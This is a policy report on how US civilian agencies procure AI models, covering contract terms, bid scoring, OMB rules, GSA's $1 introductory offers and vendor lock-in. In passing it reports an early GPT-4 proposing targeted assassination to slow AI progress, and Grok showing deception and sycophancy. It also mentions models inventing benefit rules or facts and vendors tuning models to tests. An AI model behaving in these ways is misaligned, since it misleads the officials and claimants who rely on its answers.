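# What civilian governments select for when they buy AI models

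## How does a civilian government buy an AI model?

Tax offices, health departments, city councils and other government bodies outside defense and intelligence now buy large AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They do this through public procurement, the process governments use to buy goods and services from outside suppliers. They usually pay for access to a model that runs on someone else's computers, rather than for a copy they can keep.

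Civilian governments' requests may influence how AI models behave, since a developer that wants the sale has a reason to meet them. The strength of that reason depends on how the purchase works. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, describes the process in detail. GAO examined 13 purchases, some of them military, and read the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. The sample is not representative, but it includes purchases that went from an initial idea through to retirement.

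### One purchase from start to finish

One of the 13 belonged to FEMA, the US disaster relief agency. FEMA wanted generative AI to help draft hazard mitigation plans, in which a community sets out how it will limit the damage from future disasters.

A purchase starts with a statement of need. For AI purchases, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies, has told agencies to bring together staff from purchasing, IT, security, privacy and law to list the likely risks (Vought, 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). Agencies must also judge whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output would be the main basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Then they research the market and, where feasible, ask vendors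 for demonstrations in realistic conditions.

The agency next chooses between awarding a new contract and ordering under an existing agreement. Soliciting bids and awarding a new contract is slow. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that an award can take two years. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, runs two programs that let agencies order under existing agreements. The Multiple Award Schedule is a catalog of preapproved vendors with established prices, and OneGov is a set of government-wide discount agreements with technology vendors. In 2025 the president ordered agencies to consolidate purchasing in GSA and to prefer commercial products, so orders under existing agreements are likely to become more common.

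FEMA could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one. That saved time but limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and officials found that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

In a competition, officials evaluate the offers against factors they set in advance. This takes expertise that many agencies lack. VA staff buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to write good evaluation factors because they lacked that expertise. After the award, the agency authorizes the system to operate, oversees the vendor's work and decides whether to renew the contract.

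Agencies do not always base renewals on performance. Another FEMA project used AI to find damaged buildings in aerial images. Officials told the vendor that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, but kept no record of this feedback. FEMA still extended the work for another 12 months. VA dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. VA had not yet put the tool into production, which presumably made it easier to drop. By February 2026, FEMA had retired both its planning tool and its damage-assessment tool.

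Governments acquire some AI without most of these steps. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot, which the vendor had offered but nobody at GSA had specified. OMB's guidance does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of fairness in vendor-controlled systems, reports that AI features also enter public bodies through cheap purchases, subscriptions and charitable donations without triggering a review. In such cases, the government may never compare one model's behavior with another's.

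US states and cities often share contracts. One state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other governments adopt the resulting contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms, and reports that some state AI contracts run for a decade or more.

### Why the agency often has no contract with the developer

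A contracting officer with authority to sign for the government buys the model, not the caseworkers or other staff who use it. If the order goes through the catalog, GSA has already settled the main terms. The officer may buy from a reseller, or from an integrator that builds the model into a larger product. A cloud company may host the model, and the developer that trained it can be two or three contracts away from the agency.

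GSA reported a OneGov agreement with OpenAI in August 2025, but agencies can also buy ChatGPT from a reseller, as Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* shows. The government also buys directly from AI companies, including small ones. In *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, Konkel (2026) reported a direct deal with a Maryland firm in October 2026.

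GSA faced the problem when it drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Its March 2026 draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, defined a "service provider" as an entity that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system but is not a party to the contract. The draft made the contractor answerable for every such company. Vendors objected, and in June GSA revised the clause to define four roles, each with its own duties. The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* lists them as developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider.

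GSA removed the four roles from the final clause, in force since October 19, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a subcontractor is now any supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. The main contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model for the government's data, and must use "best efforts" in vetting them. A developer whose model runs entirely on another company's servers, and which never handles government data, may therefore have no obligations to the agency. The agency can still complain to the reseller or integrator, but neither can retrain the model.

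### Where a preference can enter

A government that cares about some quality in a model can make it a pass/fail condition, a scored criterion or a contract term. The choice affects how hard vendors work on that quality.

A pass/fail condition is a requirement a bid must meet before the buyer will consider it. For example, GSA requires cloud providers to hold an authorization from FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services, or to be in the process of getting one. A lower price can't make up for failing the condition. Vendors also gain nothing by exceeding it, so pass/fail conditions work best for qualities where a minimum is enough.

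When a criterion is scored, a bid earns points for it that are added to its points for price and other qualities. The share of points assigned to safe behavior shows how much the government values it. Suppose an agency gives 50 points for price, 40 for technical performance and 10 for how reliably the model declines harmful requests. A vendor with a poor record on refusals can lose all 10 points and make up for them with a lower price. A vendor with an excellent record has a reason to improve further, but only as much as the 10 points are worth to it.

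A contract term binds the vendor after the award, and the buyer enforces it by demanding correction, withholding payment or ending the contract. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes several terms about model behavior in the GSA clause. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails or the truthfulness of its output. The government may run its own automated tests and may suspend use at any time.

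Terms like these are useful only to the extent that the buyer can check compliance. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) argues that buyers need requirements they can verify, and that ordinary usability requirements are inadequate for systems whose behavior is probabilistic. The same model can answer a question well in the demonstration and badly a month later, even if the product hasn't changed.

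### What counts as a safety property

Safety properties are features of a model's behavior: honesty, refusing harmful requests, staying within its instructions and failing in predictable ways. Buyers use the word "safety" more loosely and may mean data security (outsiders cannot get at the information), privacy (the vendor handles personal data properly) or compliance with the law. All of these matter, but they are separate from how the model behaves. An honest model can run on a badly protected server, and a chatbot that runs on an authorized cloud, keeps all its data in the country and leaks nothing can still tell a claimant about a benefit rule that does not exist.

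In practice, contracts mix these categories. GSA's clause is mainly about safeguarding government data, but it also includes terms on accuracy and guardrails. The Federation of American Scientists sorted the provisions of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% were standard boilerplate, while 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity, 5.3% with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. None of these is quite a safety property. Transparency comes closest, because it can help a buyer learn how a model behaves.

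A government can also list political requirements alongside safety properties. When GSA added leading AI models to its catalog in August 2025, its purchasing commissioner, Josh Gruenbaum, said the agency was looking for "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". Truthfulness is a safety property. Freedom from ideological bias may be one too, or it may be a demand for answers that suit the government in power, depending on who judges the bias and how.

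### The market-pressure argument

One argument for expecting buyers to improve the behavior of AI models is that customers reject products that are unreliable or deceive them, so AI that sells must already behave reasonably well. The economist Robin Hanson gave a short version in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023). He says that many firms supply many AIs, and that law and competition push those firms to offer systems that behave lawfully and give customers more of what they want.

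The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expand on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Organizations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less critical tasks. If a robot broke traffic laws because its owner had asked it to get paperclips as quickly as possible, the owner would not send it out again. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

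Language models provide some support as well. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". It once proposed targeted assassination to slow AI progress. OpenAI tuned the public version with human feedback, training it towards the answers that people rated highest. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* uses the case to argue that such training easily pays for itself, because the resulting model is both safer and worth more to customers.

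Much of this argument seems right for faults that users can see, but its proponents concede a good deal about faults that users can't see. Hanson allows that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways customers cannot see, though he thinks this is rare. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that consumers find product safety hard to assess, so markets often fail without regulation. They point to social media, where nobody can easily trace a harm back to the product. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* compares well-behaved AI to solar power, which became the cheap option in many regions. But deliberate research and government support helped make solar power cheap, so the comparison hardly shows that customers alone can make AI well-behaved.

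Market pressure works only if the buyer notices bad behavior, cares about it and can leave. A private subscriber who gets a bad answer is annoyed by it and cancels. In a government, these roles are split among several people. The caseworker may notice a wrong answer, but the contracting officer has the power to end the contract, and the person who suffers from the answer may be a claimant, who is not a customer.

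Each assumption is open to doubt for a civilian buyer. Agencies may not notice a model's faults. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that they often lack meaningful visibility into the AI they buy and struggle to interpret vendors' answers on a standard fact sheet of 23 questions. Officials may not care how often a model makes things up, because they have to stay within a budget and answer to an auditor and a minister who may not ask about it. Leaving a vendor may mean retraining staff, moving data and running another slow competition. When a buyer depends on a vendor because leaving would cost more than staying, this is called vendor lock-in.

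### Reinforce, distort or replace

State buyers could affect market pressure in three ways.

Government buyers reinforce market pressure on developers if they push for the same good behavior that attentive private customers want, and push harder or more expertly. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) takes a hopeful view, counting procurement, along with insurance, auditing and due diligence, among the market mechanisms that can reward responsible development. If this view is right, we would expect safety properties to carry enough weight in scoring to change who wins, agencies to test models themselves and sometimes drop one because of what it did, and vendors to carry improvements made for the government into the product they sell to everyone (known as spillover).

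State buyers distort market pressure if they prefer well-behaved models but give more weight to other qualities, such as a low price, domestic ownership, a security certificate or compatibility with software they already have. Developers would then put their effort into those qualities. Better-behaved models would probably lose to cheaper or more local ones, and governments would probably renew contracts for models with known faults because switching is expensive. This can happen without anyone intending it. The FEMA officials who gave up post-award testing, for example, were trying to meet a deadline.

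Government purchasing rules replace market pressure if political authorities decide what counts as good behavior and use access to government sales to impose it. One sign would be a vendor changing its model after an order from officials, when users had not complained. Requirements would also shift when governments or their priorities changed, and a vendor could lose its government business over a political dispute even though the staff who used its model were satisfied with it.

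More than one of these can hold at once, in different countries or even in a single contract. Vendors may also treat government requirements as paperwork and change nothing, in which case none of these holds. Requirements that sound like safety properties will be the hardest to classify. Under the GSA clause, the government may test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. This wording allows the government to test whether a model invents benefit rules, as a careful private customer would. It also allows tests of whether answers on disputed questions match the administration's view, which would replace the customer's judgment with the government's.

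## How much do safety properties count in choosing a winner?

Official guidance on buying AI treats safety properties mainly as contract terms or advice. The main documents in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada do not specify how many points a bid should earn for safe behavior. They also do not require a model to meet a minimum level of honesty or reliable refusal before its vendor can bid.

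### What the guidance asks for

The main US rules are in OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, which covers solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and older contracts renewed since then. It directs agencies to test products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, to learn what each can and cannot do. It does not list behaviors to test for or specify how much the results should count.

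A footnote suggests evaluation criteria such as standard interfaces that let products from different vendors work together, documentation that makes it easier to hand a tool to a new vendor, open-source licenses and transparent pricing. These all help the government avoid lock-in or overcharging, but a model could do well on every one and still invent benefit rules.

The memorandum also requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system handles in real use and should be kept from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its model to the test. The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then watch closely and ask for results detailed enough to reproduce, if practicable.

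OMB's memorandum M-25-22 requires that agencies be able to find out when a model behaves badly, but it only encourages them to require that vendors correct unacceptable behavior or go back to an earlier version when a new one falls short. GSA's new clause fills part of this gap, and a later memorandum, M-26-04, adds documents that vendors of language models must supply.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) go further on paper. Public bodies can attach them to contracts for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter set covers other AI. Both sets are non-binding templates, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains. The full set makes model behavior a contract term. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against preset metrics and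 thresholds, for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. If the system later falls short, the supplier must correct it immediately. The buyer may audit once a year and after any substantial change, and a supplier that doesn't repair the faults by the deadline is in default.

The template doesn't set the thresholds. Its annex on accuracy consists of one instruction to the buyer: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the article that relies on this annex an "empty shell". He expects buyers to fill the gap by citing technical standards, negotiating with the vendor or asking bidders to propose their own levels. In each case the public body ends up accepting rules that someone else wrote. Few buyers have the expertise to fill in the annexes well, and those that do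 have little need for the template.

The Commission has some excuse, because no central template could set the right accuracy level for both a translation tool and a system that screens benefit claims. But the Commission could have offered worked examples for common uses, and Sanchez-Graells asks for a library of such options.

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise buyers to address the technical and ethical limits of AI when they evaluate bids, and to avoid "black box" algorithms, but let them decide how much weight to give these factors. Canada's main requirements apply to the use of AI rather than its purchase. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a federal department must complete an impact assessment before it puts an automated decision system into operation, and its duties grow with the likely impact. The government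 must also keep a contractual right to access and test proprietary software.

### What buyers do in practice

The Federation of American Scientists' count of contract provisions, described above, covers more than 1,000 AI contracts in three US states. The low shares for transparency and for fairness and accountability suggest that few states negotiate much about how a system behaves. But a share of provisions is a crude measure, since one well-drafted provision can bind a vendor more tightly than many standard ones. The Federation also says that states usually judge bids on cost, the vendor's qualifications and compliance with existing regulations.

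*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build their own AI and depended on vendors, and employees said they had little leverage over those vendors. Some cities had begun to add AI-specific criteria to their purchasing. But the cities also let employees acquire tools below a certain cost without the usual checks.

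Some cities ask vendors to describe their systems on the standard fact sheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* draws on interviews with nine vendor employees and ten public officials, and on 39 completed fact sheets. Vendors often saw the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and many answers lacked the detail on design and evaluation that a buyer would need. The coalition's review mostly checks that the form is complete. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require such fact sheets before they award or renew a contract. That would create a pass/fail condition, but a vendor could meet it just by completing the form.

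Both interview studies probably overstate how much attention the average local government pays to AI risks. Johnson and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and ended up with mostly large cities, while the fact-sheet study recruited from organizations in the coalition and agencies already evaluating or using AI. European governments may not do much better. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, by a Finnish team, argues that principles such as transparency and human oversight rarely become explicit requirements, which leaves the vendor to decide how people will work with the system.

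Interviews and counts of provisions do not show how many points safe behavior earned in a particular competition, but arithmetic can at least show how a given number of points would affect who wins.

### What five points can buy

Suppose an agency gives up to 40 points for price and 5 for safe behavior, and two bids are equal in everything else. Each bid's price score is the lowest price divided by that bid's price, times 40. The safer model gets all 5 safety points and the other gets none.

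| Bid | Price | Price points | Safety points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer model | 120 | 33.3 | 5 | 38.3 |
| Cheaper model | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The cheaper model wins by 1.7 points, even though it scored zero for safety. To win, the safer vendor would have to price its bid below about 114.3, the point at which its price score is 35 and the two totals are equal. If price is worth P points and the safer bid leads by S points on safety, its price can exceed the lowest bid by at most the fraction S/(P − S) without losing. Here that is 5/35, or about 14%.

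Real gaps in safety scores are probably smaller, because evaluators rarely give one bidder full marks and another nothing. If the two models scored 4 and 3, the safer one could charge only 2.6% more. A developer that spent money on reducing invented answers would therefore see little return from this buyer. Small weights can still decide close contests. With bids at 100 and 102, the price difference is worth less than one point, so a one-point lead on safety would win.

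A pass/fail safety threshold reverses the result in the table if the cheaper model fails. The safer model then wins at 120, and the agency pays 20 more than it would have without the threshold. If both models pass, the cheaper one wins no matter how much better the other did. The agency also needs a test it can defend, since an excluded vendor may challenge the decision. An agency could combine the two methods by setting a threshold for the worst failures and awarding points for doing better than the minimum.

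### Why a buyer might give safety few points

The people who run government AI purchases seem to care about safety, even if it gets a low weight in choosing a winner. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports interviews with more than 20 public procurement professionals. All of them agreed that AI needs different evaluation from ordinary software, that the evaluation should be independent, and that governments should deal with the risks before they buy. It is easy to agree with this in an interview, when no budget is at stake, but their answers are still some evidence that indifference doesn't explain the low weight.

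Some buyers may want to reward safety but not know how to score it, like the VA staff who struggled to write evaluation factors for their benefits system. Price is much easier to compare, and a score based on it is easier to defend.

A buyer may also assume that every major model is safe enough and so see no reason to award points for safety, just as a city buying cars from established manufacturers might not score the brakes. The US government seems to have made roughly this assumption for USAi, a federal platform that offers agencies models from several companies. According to Hickok, the government stated that it did not "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers."

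This assumption is reasonable only if the available models differ little in the ways that matter to the agency. Hickok, whose organization has long pressed OMB for stricter rules, offers xAI's Grok as a counterexample. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document that describes a model's risks and test results. In a card published later, xAI acknowledged deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce them. The government still kept expanding its use of Grok. These agencies were mostly relying on the developers' own accounts of their models, rather than on independent tests like the crash tests available to car buyers.

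Finally, a buyer may handle safety through rules on use. The same model may be harmless when it drafts a meeting summary and dangerous when it helps decide who loses a benefit. On this view, scoring the model's safety in general makes little sense, and the agency should buy a capable model and control what staff do with it.

### The US rules for high-impact uses

The most developed rules of this kind are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. They apply to high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. The memorandum lists uses presumed to qualify, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition in law enforcement, deciding who is eligible for benefits, and detecting fraud against government services.

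For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices. The first three are to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, and monitor it once it is in use. An agency without access to the model's code or data can test it by sending it questions and examining the answers. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The other four practices are to train the staff who operate the system, keep suitable human oversight, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback from users and the public.

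Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and had to stop any use that did not comply. The rules allow two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year.

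Compliance has been patchy. Early in 2026, MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) studied the inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI, and found 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 for 2025. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk measures. Agencies may have done work they didn't record, and many entries date from before the deadline, so this figure does not mean that 85% broke the rules.

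For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. The VA had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered nor posted an update. These are mostly the agencies' own statements, but the withdrawals suggest that the deadline had some effect.

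Agencies have reported few waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies to use one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department waived the tool's independent review, but the rules did not require one because the department had not classed the tool as high-impact. Most agencies list no waivers in their inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report any they grant, so either they granted very few or their reporting is incomplete.

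Agencies need fewer waivers when they can decide that a use is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that they did so in the 2025 inventory for 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Many agencies argued that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the wording may confuse some officials and serve as a loophole for others. Usually an AI system informs a person who then makes the decision, and it is hard to tell how much that person relied on it.

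Some of these decisions are surely right. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky under the earlier rules, 85% kept a high-impact label, but 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

The high-impact label can fail, as it did at the Small Business Administration. The agency reported no high-impact uses in the spring of 2026, but in September its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Its inventory also omitted a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all six recommendations that resulted.

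Rules on use therefore help explain why US agencies might give safety few points, but they cover only about 12% of the uses in the inventory. General chatbots mostly fall outside them. The Department of Energy, for example, removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. When employees use these chatbots for everyday work, agencies depend largely on the guardrails the developer has chosen.

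Even full compliance would put limited pressure on developers. An agency can train its staff, add a human reviewer and open an appeals process without asking the vendor to change the model. These steps may protect the public well, but the developer loses nothing if its model makes them necessary. Testing and monitoring could put some pressure on the developer if the agency uses the results when it next compares bids or decides whether to renew the contract.

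## What do low introductory prices and lock-in select for?

When officials compare bids, a lower price can easily outweigh safer behavior. In August 2025, GSA began offering federal agencies several leading models at prices so low that the differences between them hardly mattered. By the time the first of these offers ended, about 3.5 million federal employees had access to the models, and at least one large department was reluctant to give its model up.

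### The offers and what replaced them

On August 6, 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Six days later, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, which GSA (2025) presented as a way to equip every federal employee. Google followed with Gemini at 47 cents. In September, xAI offered Grok at 42 cents until March 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) describes this as the lowest price and longest term of any OneGov agreement at that point. GSA made the agreement despite objections from some Democrats in Congress and dozens of left-leaning advocacy groups that Grok produced inaccuracies and hate speech.

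Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that also sells generative AI to the government, protested the offers to GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the company argued that a $1 price was out of line with commercial practice, risked "an impermissible vendor lock-in scenario" and would frustrate later competition. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reports that Ask Sage also said ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without federal security authorization. OpenAI was not on the list of FedRAMP-authorized products at the time, though it had said it was working towards joining. Ask Sage later raised the same basic issues against the Gemini offer, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

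In December 2025, GAO dismissed the protests over OpenAI and Anthropic without ruling on any of these points. GSA had changed the price list in its existing contract with the reseller Carahsoft rather than awarding a new contract, and GAO generally does not review changes to existing contracts. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the contract's original scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder can use that exception. Ask Sage also sold its product through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier with no standing to protest. The US government can therefore bring in a model for almost nothing in a way that a competing supplier may be unable to challenge at GAO.

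A price like this favors developers that can afford to give their product away for a year. A smaller company that needs to cover its costs cannot match it, however well its model behaves. In a scored competition like the one above, where each bid's points for price depend on its ratio to the lowest price, a 42-cent bid would leave every vendor charging a normal price with almost no points for price.

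The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to end on September 30, 2026, according to the August version of GSA's *OneGov IT* listing. OpenAI was the first to replace its offer with pay-per-use pricing. GSA (2026) calls the new agreement the first in the next phase of its AI strategy. Agencies get 50% off the price of tokens, the units of text by which developers bill usage, with no access fee or minimum purchase. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026) and then agreed to a 40% discount on tokens. Google has extended its introductory price twice, most recently to February 28, 2027, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

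The current terms below come from GSA's *Buy SI* page, as updated on November 25, 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new name for AI.)

| Model | Introductory price | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
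| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

GSA's August 2026 listing priced Claude at $1 per user, while GAO described the offer as $1 per agency. Either way, the price was a tiny fraction of what a business would pay.

### Loss leaders and the "buying-in" rule

Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean for procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the OneGov prices work like a shop's loss leader, a product sold below cost to attract customers who will spend more later. In a March 2026 paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she wrote that a nominal price makes the deal look exciting and low-risk, but the real costs arrive later, when the agency depends on the product and has less power to negotiate.

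Her legal basis is a passage on "buying-in" in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases. A vendor buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later by raising the price of the contract or overcharging for the next one. The regulation does not forbid low bids, but it tells contracting officers to stop vendors from recovering such losses, and suggests getting a price commitment at the start that covers as much of the program as is practical.

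The first OneGov offers gave agencies little information about prices after the promotion. On its Gemini page, Carahsoft told agencies that they would have to renew "at a per user price", but the passage FedScoop quotes doesn't include the price. Carahsoft said on its ChatGPT page that prices would depend on the number of users, and didn't mention renewal on its Claude page. Tillipman wants vendors to commit in advance to a price for after the promotion, and wants GSA to make public disclosure of such terms a condition of taking part.

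GSA says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm when the new ChatGPT agreement came out in September 2026, said that charging for use was the next logical step as AI became part of regular operations. GSA estimates that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reports that a NASA procurement official said the deals had helped his agency to "prove value". A GSA director said that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts. She also said that prices would "eventually increase".

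The claim about adoption is easier to accept than the claim about savings. The $1.4 billion in claimed savings comes to $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. Agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have bought the same access at the higher price, and many would presumably have bought less or nothing. Employees with access also may not use it. OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that it had over a million users across federal, state and local government.

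GSA's argument about trials is stronger. An agency could buy ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok together for $1.89, give all three the same work, and choose the one that invented the fewest facts, since price would hardly matter. This would have been an unusually good opportunity to choose a model for its safety properties, but the offers did not require agencies to make any such comparison.

So far, events support part of Tillipman's case. OpenAI and Anthropic began charging substantial prices after agencies had used their products for a year. Anthropic estimates that its new 40% discount will save the government $1 billion (Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026)). If the company measured this against its list prices, governments would still pay it $1.5 billion. But a price well below list, fixed for more than two years, is hardly the overcharging that the buying-in rule is meant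 to prevent. The ChatGPT agreement also includes "most-favored" pricing protections and requires OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and savings, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarizes GSA's listing. The prices agencies face when the discounts expire at the end of 2028 will be a harder test of whether they are overcharged.

An agency also can't predict its bill from a discount on tokens. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites warnings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester that usage-based costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the total. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. Pay-per-use pricing does give an agency's budget office a reason to care about reliability, because the agency pays twice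 if a model gives a useless answer and the employee has to ask again. Under a flat fee of $1, the vendor bore the cost of the repeated request.

### How an agency becomes locked in

Lock-in usually begins with habit. Employees learn how to phrase requests for one model, what it does well and which of its answers to double-check. Tillipman thinks such habits matter more in the OneGov deals than traditional technical barriers. She told a webinar that most people stay with whatever they have because switching is a pain, and that she would weep if she had to delete her Claude account and the projects in it.

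Teams then build on the model by saving instructions that produce a usable letter, setting up assistants for particular tasks and connecting the chatbot to other software. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to rewrite and retest all of this before the agency can switch. The current product also fills up with conversations, uploaded documents and half-finished projects. The agency may own this material but struggle to use it elsewhere if the vendor exports it in a format that a rival's product cannot read.

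Security approval also makes it harder to switch systems. An official has to authorize a new system before employees can use it with government data, even if the old one is already approved. GSA recommends that agencies build on other agencies' authorizations. This saves work, but it makes the most widely used products the easiest to adopt, which puts newcomers at a further disadvantage.

How an agency reaches a model also affects how easily it can switch to another. An application programming interface, or API, lets the agency's own software send requests to a model. The agency can build its own chatbot on an API and later replace the model behind it, while employees keep the same screen and saved work. An agency that has only the vendor's finished app must move its people, documents and workflows all at once. The $1 offers were for finished products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude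 for Enterprise. Anthropic says that its October 2026 agreement is the first to apply the discount to all its products, including the API. Agencies thus got discounted access to Claude's API more than a year after they got the discounted app.

### Staying with a worse model

A buyer stays with its vendor as long as the gain from leaving is smaller than the cost of switching. The gain has two parts: the money saved on price and the value of getting a better model. If leaving would save *d* dollars a year on price and *b* dollars a year in trouble caused by the current model's worse behavior, and the agency plans over *T* years, it leaves only when

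*T* × (*d* + *b*) > *S*,

where *S* is the one-time cost of switching.

A hypothetical agency pays $2.0 million a year to renew its current model. A rival would charge $1.6 million a year, but switching would cost $1.5 million in retraining, rebuilt workflows and security reviews. In the first case, the two models behave equally well. Switching would save the agency $0.8 million over two years, $0.7 million less than it would cost, so the agency keeps its current model.

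That $0.7 million, or $350,000 a year over two years, also protects the vendor if its model gets worse. Suppose an update makes the model invent more facts, and employees spend $300,000 worth of time each year correcting them. The gain from leaving rises to $700,000 a year, or $1.4 million over two years, which is still less than $1.5 million. The agency would be right to stay, at least by its own accounts, so the vendor would lose nothing, and a rival that spent money to avoid the same fault would gain nothing from this customer.

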